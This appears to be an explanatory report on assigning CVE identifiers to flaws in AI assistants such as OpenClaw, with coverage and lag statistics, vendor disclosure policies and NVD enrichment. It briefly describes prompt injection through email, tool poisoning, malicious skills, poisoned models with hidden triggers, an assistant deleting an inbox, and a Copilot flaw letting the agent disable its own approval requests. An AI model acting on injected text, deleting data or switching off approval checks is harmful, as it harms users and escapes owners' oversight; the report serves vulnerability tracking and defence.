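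A malicious skill gets no CVE ID if its author wrote it to do harm, as with the finance skill on ClawHub. If an attacker adds malicious code to a legitimate skill, a CNA may assign one, because the attacker has made the product harm its users. The malicious releases of Nx in 2025 were this kind of compromise. Sometimes the CNA would have to find out whether the skill was ever legitimate.

A dangerous default in an MCP server usually counts as a vulnerability. For example, if a server accepts connections from any machine on the network without a login, anyone on that network can use its tools. A CNA should treat a default that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but may decide otherwise if the default is consistently documented and widely known. If the owner deliberately opened a server that was closed by default, the CNA normally shouldn't assign an ID. In its pilot for AI companies,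 the CVE Program also tells participants not to assign an ID to a flaw that strangers can reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

Some MCP problems affect many programs. For example, any assistant that puts tool descriptions into the model's context risks tool poisoning. If an assistant can use the protocol securely by storing a fingerprint of each description and asking the user about changes, each vulnerable assistant that doesn't do this needs its own CVE ID. If no assistant can use descriptions securely, the whole problem gets a single ID. A CNA that can't tell which case applies should assign separate IDs.

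A destructive mistake with no attacker, such as the deletion of the Meta director's inbox, normally falls outside the definition because nobody exploited anything. It would count as a vulnerability if the program had a confirmation setting that failed, since that would break an explicit policy, or if an outsider could cause the same lapse on purpose, perhaps by sending enough mail to push the owner's instruction out of the assistant's context.

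### Should a model have CVE IDs of its own?

In all six cases, the CVE ID would go to a program. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that nearly all CVE IDs for AI systems should. A model is a file of numbers called weights, and it does nothing until a framework loads it and an application gives it input. NVIDIA compares it to a database. When an attacker enters a query into a web form, the database runs the query as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed it on.

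NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE ID would help users find and fix it. The company thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

It applies the test to several kinds of attack. People can copy a model by sending it unlimited queries, so the service should limit them. They can also extract training data or trick the model into misclassifying a picture, but every model is open to such attacks to some degree. If malicious code runs when a program loads a model file, the fault is in the file format or the framework, and a safer format removes it.

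The exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, for instance so that a hidden trigger changes its answers. Users can then look for the specific compromised weight file and replace it. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE ID may be useful here, though it thinks checks on where data and models come from are often better.

The argument works well for OpenClaw's group chats, where the program had mislabelled strangers' messages. People would find the fix through one ID for OpenClaw, but not through separate IDs for the five models tested.

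The comparison with databases is weaker for injected email, because a programmer can reliably separate a database query from the data in it, but nobody has an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in a model's context. The choice of model also matters, since attacks on OpenClaw outside group chats succeeded far more often with some models than with others. An owner would want to know this, but a success rate is hard to present as a defect that a later version fixes.

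NVIDIA's second question is also its own addition. A CNA is not allowed to refuse a model just because it is AI, and clause 4.2.14 still calls for one ID when there is no secure way to use a shared technology. But a CNA can agree with NVIDIA that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability in the first place.

Others want model flaws recorded, even if not in CVE. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker before the public, has worked well for software and should extend to machine learning, including problems such as bias. They also point out that a model flaw has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, since one bad answer may be due to chance.

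Choosing the threshold is difficult. With a threshold of one success in a hundred attempts, Opus 5 would have passed Anthropic's coding test, even though repeated attempts broke a third of the scenarios. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* presents the same proposal as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process, but says the proposal is mostly untested.

*Position* (2024) calls for an independent third party to monitor the reporting of AI security incidents and advise those affected. It predicts that AI agents will widen the gap between existing disclosure practice and AI security. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* prefers building on established systems such as CVE because organisations already use them. CISA once suggested that AI engineers use something like CVE for models. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* calls this a bad recommendation,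 arguing that CVE records already produce too much noise and that systems which don't behave the same way twice would add to it.

Flaws without a shared identifier are also harder to track. *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's blog post for the security company Zafran, describes findings scattered across blogs and advisories, suppliers using different names for the same problem, and scanners with nothing to look for. A separate register that recorded the model, the test and the success rate would probably suit model flaws better than CVE records do, but someone would have to run it and scanners would have to use it.

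### The playbook that has not appeared

The CVE Program has been working on its own guidance since August 2024, when it formed an AI Working Group, according to Keller. That December a board member called the matter urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide what CVE covers in AI (CVE Program, 2024). By 8 January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the board (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The plan was to pass the guidance on to CNAs once the board agreed on it.

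On 1 October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. The draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how model files are loaded, according to the CVE Program's minutes of the meeting. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Participants wanted a clearer distinction between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and they supported adding case studies to the CVE website. They hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

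The CVE Program doesn't appear to have published the playbook since then. According to Keller's second-hand account of the group's early conclusions, an injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality could. This fits how clause 4.1.6 treats guardrails, but without the playbook's text a CNA can't tell how the group would handle a borderline case such as REMS.

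### What 264 vendors accept

A flaw often has to qualify under the vendor's own reporting policy before any CNA considers it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the reporting policies of 264 AI companies, which they took from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They checked company websites, bug-bounty platforms and search engines, and found 168 documents. They then classified every passage about AI and compared archived versions to track changes up to August 2025.

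Only 46 companies dealt with AI flaws proactively. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explained in detail what they wanted researchers to report and encouraged them to report it. Another 29 just added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate channel that offered no reward.

Another 115 companies accepted reports but had not updated their policies for AI. The last 103 were restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. The researchers could find no reporting channel for the other 96. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since Piao and colleagues count 48 policies that mention AI flaws, while the 46 proactive companies and the seven refusals add up to 53.

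The next table shows how often policies listed some common types of problem as accepted or excluded.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
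| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were much more willing to accept a report about a broken security rule than one about an undesirable answer. How a researcher describes a finding may therefore affect whether a company accepts it. A researcher could report the same attack as "prompt injection" or as "unauthorised access to another customer's data", and no policy excluded the second.

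The most common reasons for exclusion were that the researcher could not show enough harm (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies mentioned problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, four mentioned low risk, and two mentioned that no patch was possible.

These policies cover what a company will accept or pay for, which isn't the same as what deserves a CVE ID. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but Cursor still fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. A flaw also doesn't need a patch to qualify for an ID, because CNAs should assign one whether or not a fix exists.

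When an application uses another company's model, a researcher who finds a flaw may not know which company to report it to. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports or name the models they depend on.

### When the maker calls it intended

OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, and its maintainers defend this as deliberate in their trust model. A CNA may accept that defence if the default is well documented and widely known. But an owner who installed OpenClaw to sort email may never have read the trust model, and an injected instruction can exploit the default immediately. A CNA could reasonably count the default as a vulnerability or not.

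What counts as a vulnerability may also change over time. The CVE Program lets CNAs recognise new kinds of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. Its example is unencrypted protocols, which people once tolerated.

Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that complete prevention may be infeasible. This reasoning is convincing when someone coaxes a chatbot into rudeness, but much less so for an assistant with tools, where the person who wrote the injection isn't the user and the session includes the user's mail. Google does accept abuse reports through a separate programme.

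OpenAI has argued that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. That is a sensible rule for a bounty, since retraining a model takes far longer than correcting a line of code. Piao and colleagues reply that such statements suggest companies are releasing products they know they can never fully fix. Anthropic, by contrast, extended its bounty programme to jailbreaks that work across many subjects.

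An intended feature can also have an unintended effect. GitHub Copilot was meant to edit project files, but it could turn off approval requests by doing so, and Microsoft treated that as a flaw (CVE-2025-53773).

If the parties still disagree after a CNA has published a record, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. When the board discussed this arrangement in October 2025, some participants wanted a group with varied perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to leave both views in the record and let users judge. At another meeting, recorded in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the board sent questions about borderline assignments and disputes to the AI Working Group.

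### The weakness class for prompt injection

A CWE number identifies a type of mistake rather than a single flaw. CWE-1427 covers programs that build a model's prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and CWE places it under command injection.

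CNAs should use this class when the mistake lies in how the program builds the prompt. CWE warns that a different class may be more suitable for a jailbreak, or for text from a third party that the program should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The fake accountant's email is an indirect prompt injection, so two careful CNAs could classify the same flaw differently.

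Cisco describes CWE-1426, a class for programs that fail to check a model's output. An assistant that follows instructions injected into an email and then runs the resulting command without checking it might fit either that class or CWE-1427, so a search for CWE-1427 alone will miss some prompt-injection flaws.

### Affected versions and severity

A CVE record should give the versions that contain the fix. This was easy for GitLab, which repaired its own code in three release lines. It is harder when an attack depends on the model, because two people can run the same version of OpenClaw with different models and face very different risks. The company that hosts a model can also change it while OpenClaw's version number stays the same.

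Version lists can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. CVE-2026-123653, published in November 2026, concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source coding assistant. A write-up linked from the record describes command execution through a project's AGENTS.md file. The record lists every release from 2.0 to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as fixed, but the original submission was about version 1.17.8. A scanner that relied on the list alone would not flag that version.

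Severity scores have a similar weakness. CNAs normally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines answers about how an attack works and what it damages into a number from 0 to 10. CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate, such as three in a hundred attempts. The damage from a prompt injection also varies with how the application uses the model, according to CWE. The same injection might only spoil a summary on one laptop but expose SSH keys on another where the owner has let the assistant run shell commands.

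The Reasonix record contains scores of 5.3, 6.3 and 7.5 under different versions of CVSS. The newest version gives it 5.3, the same score as REMS, where the attacker learned only the assistant's hidden instructions. An administrator who sorted by that score would give a flaw linked to command execution on a developer's computer the same priority as a leak of hidden instructions.

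## The OpenClaw advisories and the size of the gap

A flaw can have a severity score in its GitHub advisory but no CVE record. At the end of February 2026, about five in six of OpenClaw's published advisories had no CVE record. By early May, roughly four in five had one, mostly because one security company had decided to assign them CVE numbers.

### VulnCheck's claim to 170 flaws

OpenClaw's maintainers published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of the program becoming famous, according to Gooding's *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (2026). Customers and other security specialists began asking VulnCheck why so many of the advisories had no CVE ID. VulnCheck contacted two maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." VulnCheck also tried to claim 170 of the flaws at once through a procedure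 called dibs.

Dibs is meant for flaws that are already well known but have no CVE ID. In board minutes from November 2025, the CVE Program describes it as an experimental channel on GitHub. When an urgent flaw needed an ID, CNAs with overlapping scopes kept pointing at each other, which the Program calls the "Spider-Man" effect. Under dibs, a CNA announces that it intends to examine a flaw and perhaps assign an ID. Others can then leave the flaw alone, so it is less likely to get two IDs or none. The procedure is open to CNAs with broad scopes, such as research organisations, bug-bounty programmes and CNAs of last resort. By November they had used it successfully in just over ten cases.

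MITRE, which supervises other CNAs as a top-level Root, rejected VulnCheck's claim. It said that dibs is for a vulnerability that meets certain criteria and can't be "repurposed to categorize a Supplier, instead of a vulnerability, as 'hot.'" VulnCheck accepted that a mass claim was probably the wrong format, but it could still assign CVE IDs to the flaws individually.

Josh Bressers, vice-president of security at the software company Anchore, called the refusal "overly pedantic" because someone had offered to do the work. Others asked whether flaws with GitHub advisories needed CVE IDs.

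MITRE seems to have been right about the procedure. The minutes describe a tool for single, high-profile flaws, and claiming 170 could have kept other CNAs from assigning CVE IDs to flaws that VulnCheck might not reach for weeks. But Bressers was complaining about the result, and nothing in Gooding's account suggests that MITRE offered a faster way to get the IDs assigned.

### The order of events

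Gooding's article appeared on 10 March and doesn't give the date of VulnCheck's claim. VulnCheck was already assigning CVE IDs to OpenClaw flaws by then. Jerry Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), a public list he built with OpenClaw, had 81 CVE records on 11 March, 46 of them dated 5 March. It lists VulnCheck as the assigning CNA for six of those 46 and lists no CNA for the other 40.

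GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved one of the 46 numbers on 27 February. This is weak evidence that VulnCheck had started work on OpenClaw by then, because CNAs can reserve numbers in batches before they know which flaws will need them. In March VulnCheck reserved two numbers within a millisecond of each other and used both for OpenClaw flaws that became public six days later.

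The totals fit a claim made either before or after 5 March. At the end of February, 35 OpenClaw flaws had CVE records. Adding the 170 without IDs gives 205, which matches the "more than 200" advisories in Gooding's description of the claim. The project's security page listed 255 advisories by 10 March, and subtracting the 81 flaws with records leaves 174, also close to 170. The earlier date seems more likely, since "more than 200" would be an odd way to describe 255.

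If so, VulnCheck made its claim around the end of February and published the first large batch of records within about a week. Whether MITRE had refused by then is unclear, but the refusal didn't stop VulnCheck from assigning CVE numbers.

### Coverage depends on what is counted

Coverage is the share of publicly disclosed, eligible flaws that have a CVE record on a given date:

coverage = eligible public flaws with a CVE record ÷ all eligible public flaws

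For OpenClaw, both numbers are uncertain. The table compares several ways of calculating the share, using the advisory counts from Suwansathit and colleagues where no better total exists.

| Date, 2026 | Flaws counted as having a CVE ID | Divided by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | 35 CVE records | 223 advisories counted by Suwansathit and colleagues | 16% |
| 11 March | 11 advisories shown with a CVE ID by Gamblin | 158 advisories in the same list | 7% |
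| 10–11 March | 81 CVE records | 255 advisories on OpenClaw's own page | 32% |
| Early May | 39 advisories with a CVE ID, from flyingpenguin | 113 advisories in GitHub's database | 35% |
| Early May | The same 39, plus 6 flaws with only a CVE record | 119 | 38% |
| 6 May | 413 CVE records | At least 509 advisories | about 81% |

The two March figures differ so much because Gamblin's tracker did not match every advisory to its CVE record. CVE-2026-28363, the shortened-option flaw in OpenClaw's command checker, got its record on 27 February. One part of the tracker linked that record to its GitHub advisory, but another part listed the advisory without a CVE ID. The tracker's list of 158 also left out many advisories that had CVE records. The 32 per cent figure is therefore much closer to the truth.

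The figures from flyingpenguin have a similar problem. It counted 39 advisories with CVE IDs and 74 without, which puts coverage at 35 per cent. Including the six flaws that had only a CVE record raises coverage to 38 per cent, because they count in both the numerator and the denominator. Adding them only to the total would wrongly lower it to 33 per cent.

But flyingpenguin's 113 advisories can't be all that GitHub's database had received. In March, Gamblin's list contained 113 advisories from that database, plus 45 found only on OpenClaw's own page. Since 39 of flyingpenguin's advisories were published on 17 April, its set must be missing at least 39 of the March ones. GitHub might have withdrawn some, but an incomplete download seems more likely. The claim that two-thirds of OpenClaw's flaws had no CVE ID in May therefore applies only to flyingpenguin's sample.

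The last row avoids this problem by using all 413 CVE records that flyingpenguin found. Its total is the 39 advisories of 17 April plus the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues had counted two days earlier. OpenClaw published more advisories on 24 and 25 April, so the real total was higher and the coverage somewhat lower. But duplicate advisories inflate the total, which makes coverage look lower than it is.

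### Duplicates and doubtful entries

A duplicate advisory can make a flaw with a CVE ID look like one without. The one-click takeover has the ID CVE-2026-25253, but Gamblin's list also contains a second advisory for it, titled "Duplicate Advisory", without an ID. The shortened-option flaw already had a CVE record, but its main advisory and its duplicate both appear without an ID, so a simple count would treat it as two flaws without records.

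Duplicate advisories continued to appear. Corgea's list of OpenClaw advisories includes one, without a CVE ID, for a flaw of severity 7.5 in the adapter for the Chinese chat service QQ. If a set of 500 advisories included 400 with CVE IDs and 50 duplicates without them, CVE coverage would be 80 per cent before removing the duplicates and 89 per cent afterwards.

Removing entries with repeated titles from Gamblin's tracker would drop a real flaw from the list. The tracker gives CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 the same title, about malicious code in the control panel, but the second record describes a skill-packaging script that could include private files by mistake.

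Some advisories may not be eligible for a CVE ID. One is titled "OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary", which sounds more like an explanation of the trust model than a report of a broken rule. A CNA could reasonably decline to assign it an ID. But a CNA did assign CVE-2026-26323 to an advisory about a maintenance script that ordinary users never run. Nobody seems to have reviewed all the advisories for eligibility, so every percentage in the table is based on the assumption that nearly all of them qualify.

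### How long the numbers took

Assignment lag is the number of days from the public advisory to the publication of the CVE record. The table gives it for five OpenClaw flaws.

| Flaw | Public advisory | CVE record | Assigned by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click takeover, CVE-2026-25253 | 2 February | 1 February | MITRE | −1 day |
| Commands hidden in a project path, CVE-2026-25157 | 2 February | 4 February | GitHub | 2 days |
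| Telegram usernames, CVE-2026-28480 | 18 February | 5 March | VulnCheck | 15 days |
| Unlimited guesses at a Nextcloud Talk secret, CVE-2026-33580 | 29 March | 31 March | VulnCheck | 2 days |
| Dangerous environment variables left unblocked, CVE-2026-41332 | 29 March | 23 April | VulnCheck | 25 days |

The first lag is negative because Gamblin used the date the advisory entered GitHub's database, which was one day after the CVE record appeared. The advisory may have appeared earlier on OpenClaw's own page, so a difference of a day or two between sources means little.

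Gamblin's tracker gives both dates and the assigning CNA for eleven flaws. The five that GitHub or MITRE numbered had lags of −1 to 2 days, while the six that VulnCheck numbered had lags of 15 or 16 days. The median lag for all eleven is 15 days, far longer than any in the first group.

GitHub can have a CVE number ready when an advisory comes out, but VulnCheck was working through flaws that the maintainers had already published without one, so the delay doesn't mean that VulnCheck was slow. By the end of March, VulnCheck could publish a record within two days.

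It didn't always do so, however. OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-33580 and CVE-2026-41332 in the same version, both flaws became public on the same day, and VulnCheck assigned both CVE numbers. The wait was still 23 days longer for one than for the other.

Most of that wait seems to have come before VulnCheck started handling the flaw. According to GCVE, VulnCheck reserved the next number, CVE-2026-41333, on 20 April and published the record three days later. If it reserved CVE-2026-41332 in the same batch, about 22 of the 25 days had passed by then.

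The flaws that OpenClaw published in April didn't get CVE records in the order they were published either. flyingpenguin found that 11 CVEs for advisories from 24 and 25 April reached the National Vulnerability Database on 28 April, three or four days after publication. Of the 39 flaws published on 17 April, 24 appeared there on 5 May, 18 days after publication, and the other 15 still had no CVE ID when flyingpenguin did its count.

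Lag can be calculated only for flaws that already have a CVE record, so any average leaves out the longest waits, which have not ended. The public may also have to wait for the advisory itself. The 39 numbered advisories that flyingpenguin examined appeared up to 13 days after the versions that fixed the flaws.

### A German notice that had to be revised

The same delays show up in the work of Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). On 30 March, the BSI (2026) published a notice titled *OpenClaw: Mehrere Schwachstellen* ("several vulnerabilities"). The agency linked to 18 GitHub advisories and told users that version 2026.3.28 fixed the flaws.

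The BSI added CVE numbers to the notice on 31 March, 20 April and 23 April. After the last revision, it listed 13 numbers for the 18 advisories, or 72 per cent. The revision history doesn't show which numbers were added on each date, but eight come from earlier ranges and were probably added on 31 March. If so, coverage was 44 per cent on the day after the notice and took more than three weeks to reach 72 per cent.

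One of the 18 advisories, GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3, covers the flaw in OpenClaw's set-up program that still had no CVE ID in GitLab's database in May. It may be one of the five advisories for which the notice never listed a CVE ID. The BSI could also have stopped revising the notice before the remaining IDs appeared.

The BSI didn't wait for the CVE Program, so German readers could learn about all 18 flaws on the first day. But its staff had to update the notice three times to add CVE numbers.

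### Whether the gap closed

Most of the gap closed during the spring, mainly because VulnCheck assigned CVE records. Of the 413 OpenClaw records that flyingpenguin counted on 6 May, VulnCheck had assigned 376, GitHub 34 and MITRE three. Without VulnCheck's records, coverage would have been about 7 per cent, unless another CNA had assigned them instead.

GitHub seems to have assigned almost no CVE numbers to OpenClaw flaws after February. The 35 records from that month probably all came from GitHub or MITRE, and by May the two had assigned only 37 in total. This fits the maintainer's reply that GitHub advisories were enough, since GitHub assigns a CVE number only when a project's maintainers request one.

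The total has continued to grow. The vulnerability website *openclaw — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* listed 449 entries in May and 581 in July, but it wrongly describes OpenClaw as a platform for gathering threat intelligence, so its figures are best treated as approximate. In mid-October, Radical Notion counted 680 published CVE records, including 24 critical and 227 high-severity ones. That works out at about 1.6 new records a day since early May, compared with about six a day between 11 March and 6 May.

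Comparing the 680 records with the 509 advisories from April doesn't show that the gap had closed, because many of the newer records concern flaws found after April. No public count of advisories seems to exist for October. VulnCheck was still numbering new flaws in the summer. According to GCVE, it reserved CVE-2026-53838 on 10 June and published the record two days later.

Some flaws probably still had no CVE number. In August, *openclaw vulnerabilities*, a list by the security company Kodem, still showed several with only a GitHub identifier, including a high-severity flaw that let people other than the owner create codes for pairing a new device with the assistant. The list may have been out of date, as Gamblin's was for the shortened-option flaw, so those flaws should be checked before concluding that they had no CVE number. The best estimate of CVE coverage is still the one from May,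 about four in five.

OpenClaw was lucky that VulnCheck volunteered to get its flaws numbered. *helping scale cve* explains that the company looks for flaws that attackers are known to exploit or for which exploit code is available. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice-president of research, said that client interest had drawn the company to OpenClaw, and that it wanted the flaws numbered before anyone used them in attacks. An assistant with few corporate users might have just as many unnumbered flaws and no company willing to spend months numbering them.

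### Other software and other assistants

OpenClaw's early CVE coverage was low even for open-source software. *Threat intelligence*, a personal project that tracks GitHub advisories for open-source software, found in April that 150 of 297 advisories had a fix but no CVE ID. Of those 150, ten were critical and 55 were high-severity. The software it tracks may not be typical, but about half of its advisories had CVE IDs while OpenClaw's coverage was still rising from 16 per cent.

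The share with a CVE record is harder to calculate for the flaws that Anthropic finds with its models. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and its public dashboard listed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories for them. The CVE records equal 4.5 per cent of the reported flaws, but most of those flaws were still private and couldn't have a published record yet. Maintainers had fixed 629 of them. If all 230 records were for fixed flaws, 37 per cent of the fixed flaws would have one. Anthropic also notes that some maintainers released a fix without publishing an advisory, so giving every advisory a CVE record would still miss those flaws.

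Industry-wide counts of AI flaws start from CVE records, so they can't measure what share of flaws have one. A study presented at AISec 2025, a workshop on AI and security, automatically sorted about 128,000 CVE records and classed about 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. OpenClaw alone has since received about a third as many CVE records.

Automatic sorting is risky when the category is so small. If the software had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the unrelated records, about 630 of the 2,000 would be mistakes. The software could also have missed AI products whose records don't mention AI. And the label "relevant to AI" is broad enough to cover a library for training models as well as an assistant with access to someone's email.

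A search by weakness class finds far fewer records. In November 2026 only 29 were filed under CWE-1427, the class for programs that let outside text pass as instructions in a model's prompt. At least two OpenClaw flaws seem to fit that description but are filed elsewhere. CVE-2026-24764, which let Slack channel descriptions into the model's standing instructions, is filed under two general injection classes. CVE-2026-27001, which did the same with the name of the assistant's working folder, is filed under command injection. The count of 29 therefore reflects how CNAs label flaws more than how often prompt injection occurs.

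The available counts for commercial assistants are even smaller. Liu and colleagues cited 24 CVEs across several AI code editors. Gamblin's tracker compares all the known flaws in OpenClaw with their CVE records, but there doesn't seem to be a similar public list for Codex or Claude Code.

### What a low count can mean

An assistant with 24 CVEs isn't necessarily safer than one with 680. A low count could have several causes, and different evidence would support each.

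| Possible reason for a low count | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few flaws | Equally thorough audits of several assistants find fewer flaws in this one |
| Few reports | A new audit quickly finds many flaws that nobody had reported, or updates contain security fixes without advisories |
| Few assignments | Many public advisories have no CVE record |

OpenClaw's CVE count in February was clearly low because advisories had not been assigned CVE IDs. The advisories were public, so anyone could compare them with the CVE list. That comparison is less useful for a company that publishes few advisories, because all of them might have CVE IDs while many fixes go unannounced.

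An assistant may have few reported flaws because it has few flaws or because few of them have been reported. To find out which, two teams could search the same version without sharing their results. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 flaws. If 25 are the same, the estimated total is 48, so most of the flaws are already known. If only five are the same, the estimate is 240, and the teams have probably found just over a quarter of them.

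Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Their findings would probably overlap even more if both teams relied on the same AI model.

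## From a published identifier to an alert

After a flaw in an assistant has a fix and a CVE identifier, the people running the old version still have to hear about it. Someone has to add a severity score and a product name to the CVE record, and then a scanner has to match that name and the affected versions to an inventory of installed software. An administrator then decides how urgent the alert is and arranges the update.

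If a step before the alert fails, the administrator receives nothing, which looks the same as having nothing to fix.

### Matching a flaw to a machine

Many security tools identify software by its Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) name, a standard name made up of the vendor, product and version.

OpenClaw has changed its name twice, which can prevent a match unless someone has recorded that all three names refer to the same product. This affects the machines that most need an alert, because a copy that still has an old name probably predates the first security fixes.

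At the CVE Program's forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described the same problem for software in general. Inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw to the affected products, and poor matches produce false alarms that people have to sort by hand. According to the CVE Program, Olandt recommended package URLs, which identify software by its registry, package name and version. These are more precise than product names, but a project that changes its name usually publishes under a new package name too, so someone still has to link the two names.

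The inventory is often incomplete as well. An employee can install OpenClaw under their own user account without asking the IT department. If they install it on a home laptop or a rented server, the company's scanner never runs there, even though the assistant may hold company credentials. Searching the company network for gateways finds just the badly configured installations, because by default a gateway accepts connections only from programs on its own machine.

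Skills are even harder to match because they usually have no package name that a scanner could look up. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists the 12 software ecosystems covered by the advisories that GitHub had reviewed by August 2025. They include npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, but not ClawHub, which did not exist yet.

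Some MCP servers have package names. For example, the flawed mcp-remote program is on npm. But an assistant's settings may contain a command that downloads a server each time it is needed, so the server never appears in a list of installed software.

A scanner also has nothing to compare when a provider changes a hosted model or a remote MCP server, because the version number on the user's machine stays the same. If the provider fixes a flaw there, the user doesn't have to install anything but may still need a warning. If the flaw exposed an access token before the fix, the token's owner has to revoke it.

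Even when the name and the inventory are correct, the scanner's maker has to write a check for the flaw. Expel, a security monitoring company, examined whether the scanner makers Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published checks for the riskiest CVEs in ten AI products. Coverage was 44 per cent for three OpenClaw flaws (four of the nine combinations of flaw and scanner), 44 per cent for three flaws in Claude's tools, and 60 per cent across all ten products.

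These figures may be too low, because Expel counted only one family of Tenable's checks and Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers. But Expel chose the flaws with the most evidence of exploitation, and scanner makers have less reason to cover the hundreds of obscure OpenClaw flaws.

### What the National Vulnerability Database still enriches

Until 15 April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE record. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a rise in CVE submissions, which grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and were almost a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

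VulnCheck estimated that NIST had enriched only about 14,000, or 32 per cent, of the flaws numbered CVE-2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). Both figures can be right if much of NIST's work in 2025 went into records with older numbers.

NIST now gives priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) sets out:

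- flaws in the US catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which the cybersecurity agency CISA maintains
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as defined under a presidential order of 2021

According to early reports, NIST labels everything else "Not Scheduled". NIST's notice, which it updated two days later, also describes these records as "lowest priority". They remain in the database with whatever information the CNA supplied, but NIST doesn't plan to add more. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, which it will schedule "as resources allow".

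NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March into this category. That would include any of the 35 OpenClaw records published by the end of February that NIST had not yet enriched.

It's unclear whether an AI assistant counts as critical software. TechTarget lists five attributes, any one of which is enough, and "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources" seems to describe OpenClaw well. The product categories that Help Net Security reproduces include operating systems, web browsers, and remote access and configuration management tools, but don't mention AI assistants. OpenClaw might fit the remote access category, since it lets people control a computer from their phones, and a browser assistant might count as a browser.

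Coding assistants fit best under software development tools, a category NIST left to a later phase. NIST called its table of categories preliminary and expected CISA to provide the authoritative list. The order also predates these assistants, so its categories may be out of date.

If federal agencies use a commercial coding assistant, its flaws have a better chance of enrichment under the second criterion. OpenClaw flaws will probably stay unscheduled unless someone requests enrichment or CISA confirms that attackers are exploiting them. That delay matters because the product name would be most useful before an attack.

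Security Magazine quotes a warning that tools built to rely on NIST's CPE names may raise no alert even for a critical flaw. A CNA can still put a product name in the record itself, and some scanners use other data. But Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told The Hacker News that organisations that rely only on NIST now have no clear path to enrichment for many flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so may gain from the change, but her point follows directly from NIST's own policy.

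NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Harold Booth of NIST said the agency may still add one if the CNA's score doesn't seem to fit the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). GitHub rated OpenClaw's container-network flaw moderate, while VulnCheck scored it 9.3, and administrators can no longer count on NIST to provide a score of its own for comparison.

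### GitHub's review queue

GitHub runs a separate alert service, Dependabot, which warns developers when their project depends on a package with a known flaw. It uses only advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. Segal and colleagues examined 288,604 advisories in GitHub's database as of August 2025 and found that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, or 8.2 per cent.

Gooding cites a 2024 estimate by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, that clearing the backlog of unreviewed advisories would take about 95 years. But all 265,041 unreviewed advisories in the later study came from the National Vulnerability Database, which covers every kind of software. Many concern products, such as routers, that aren't packages in any registry GitHub supports, so Dependabot would have no use for them. The 8.2 per cent therefore isn't the chance that GitHub will review an OpenClaw advisory.

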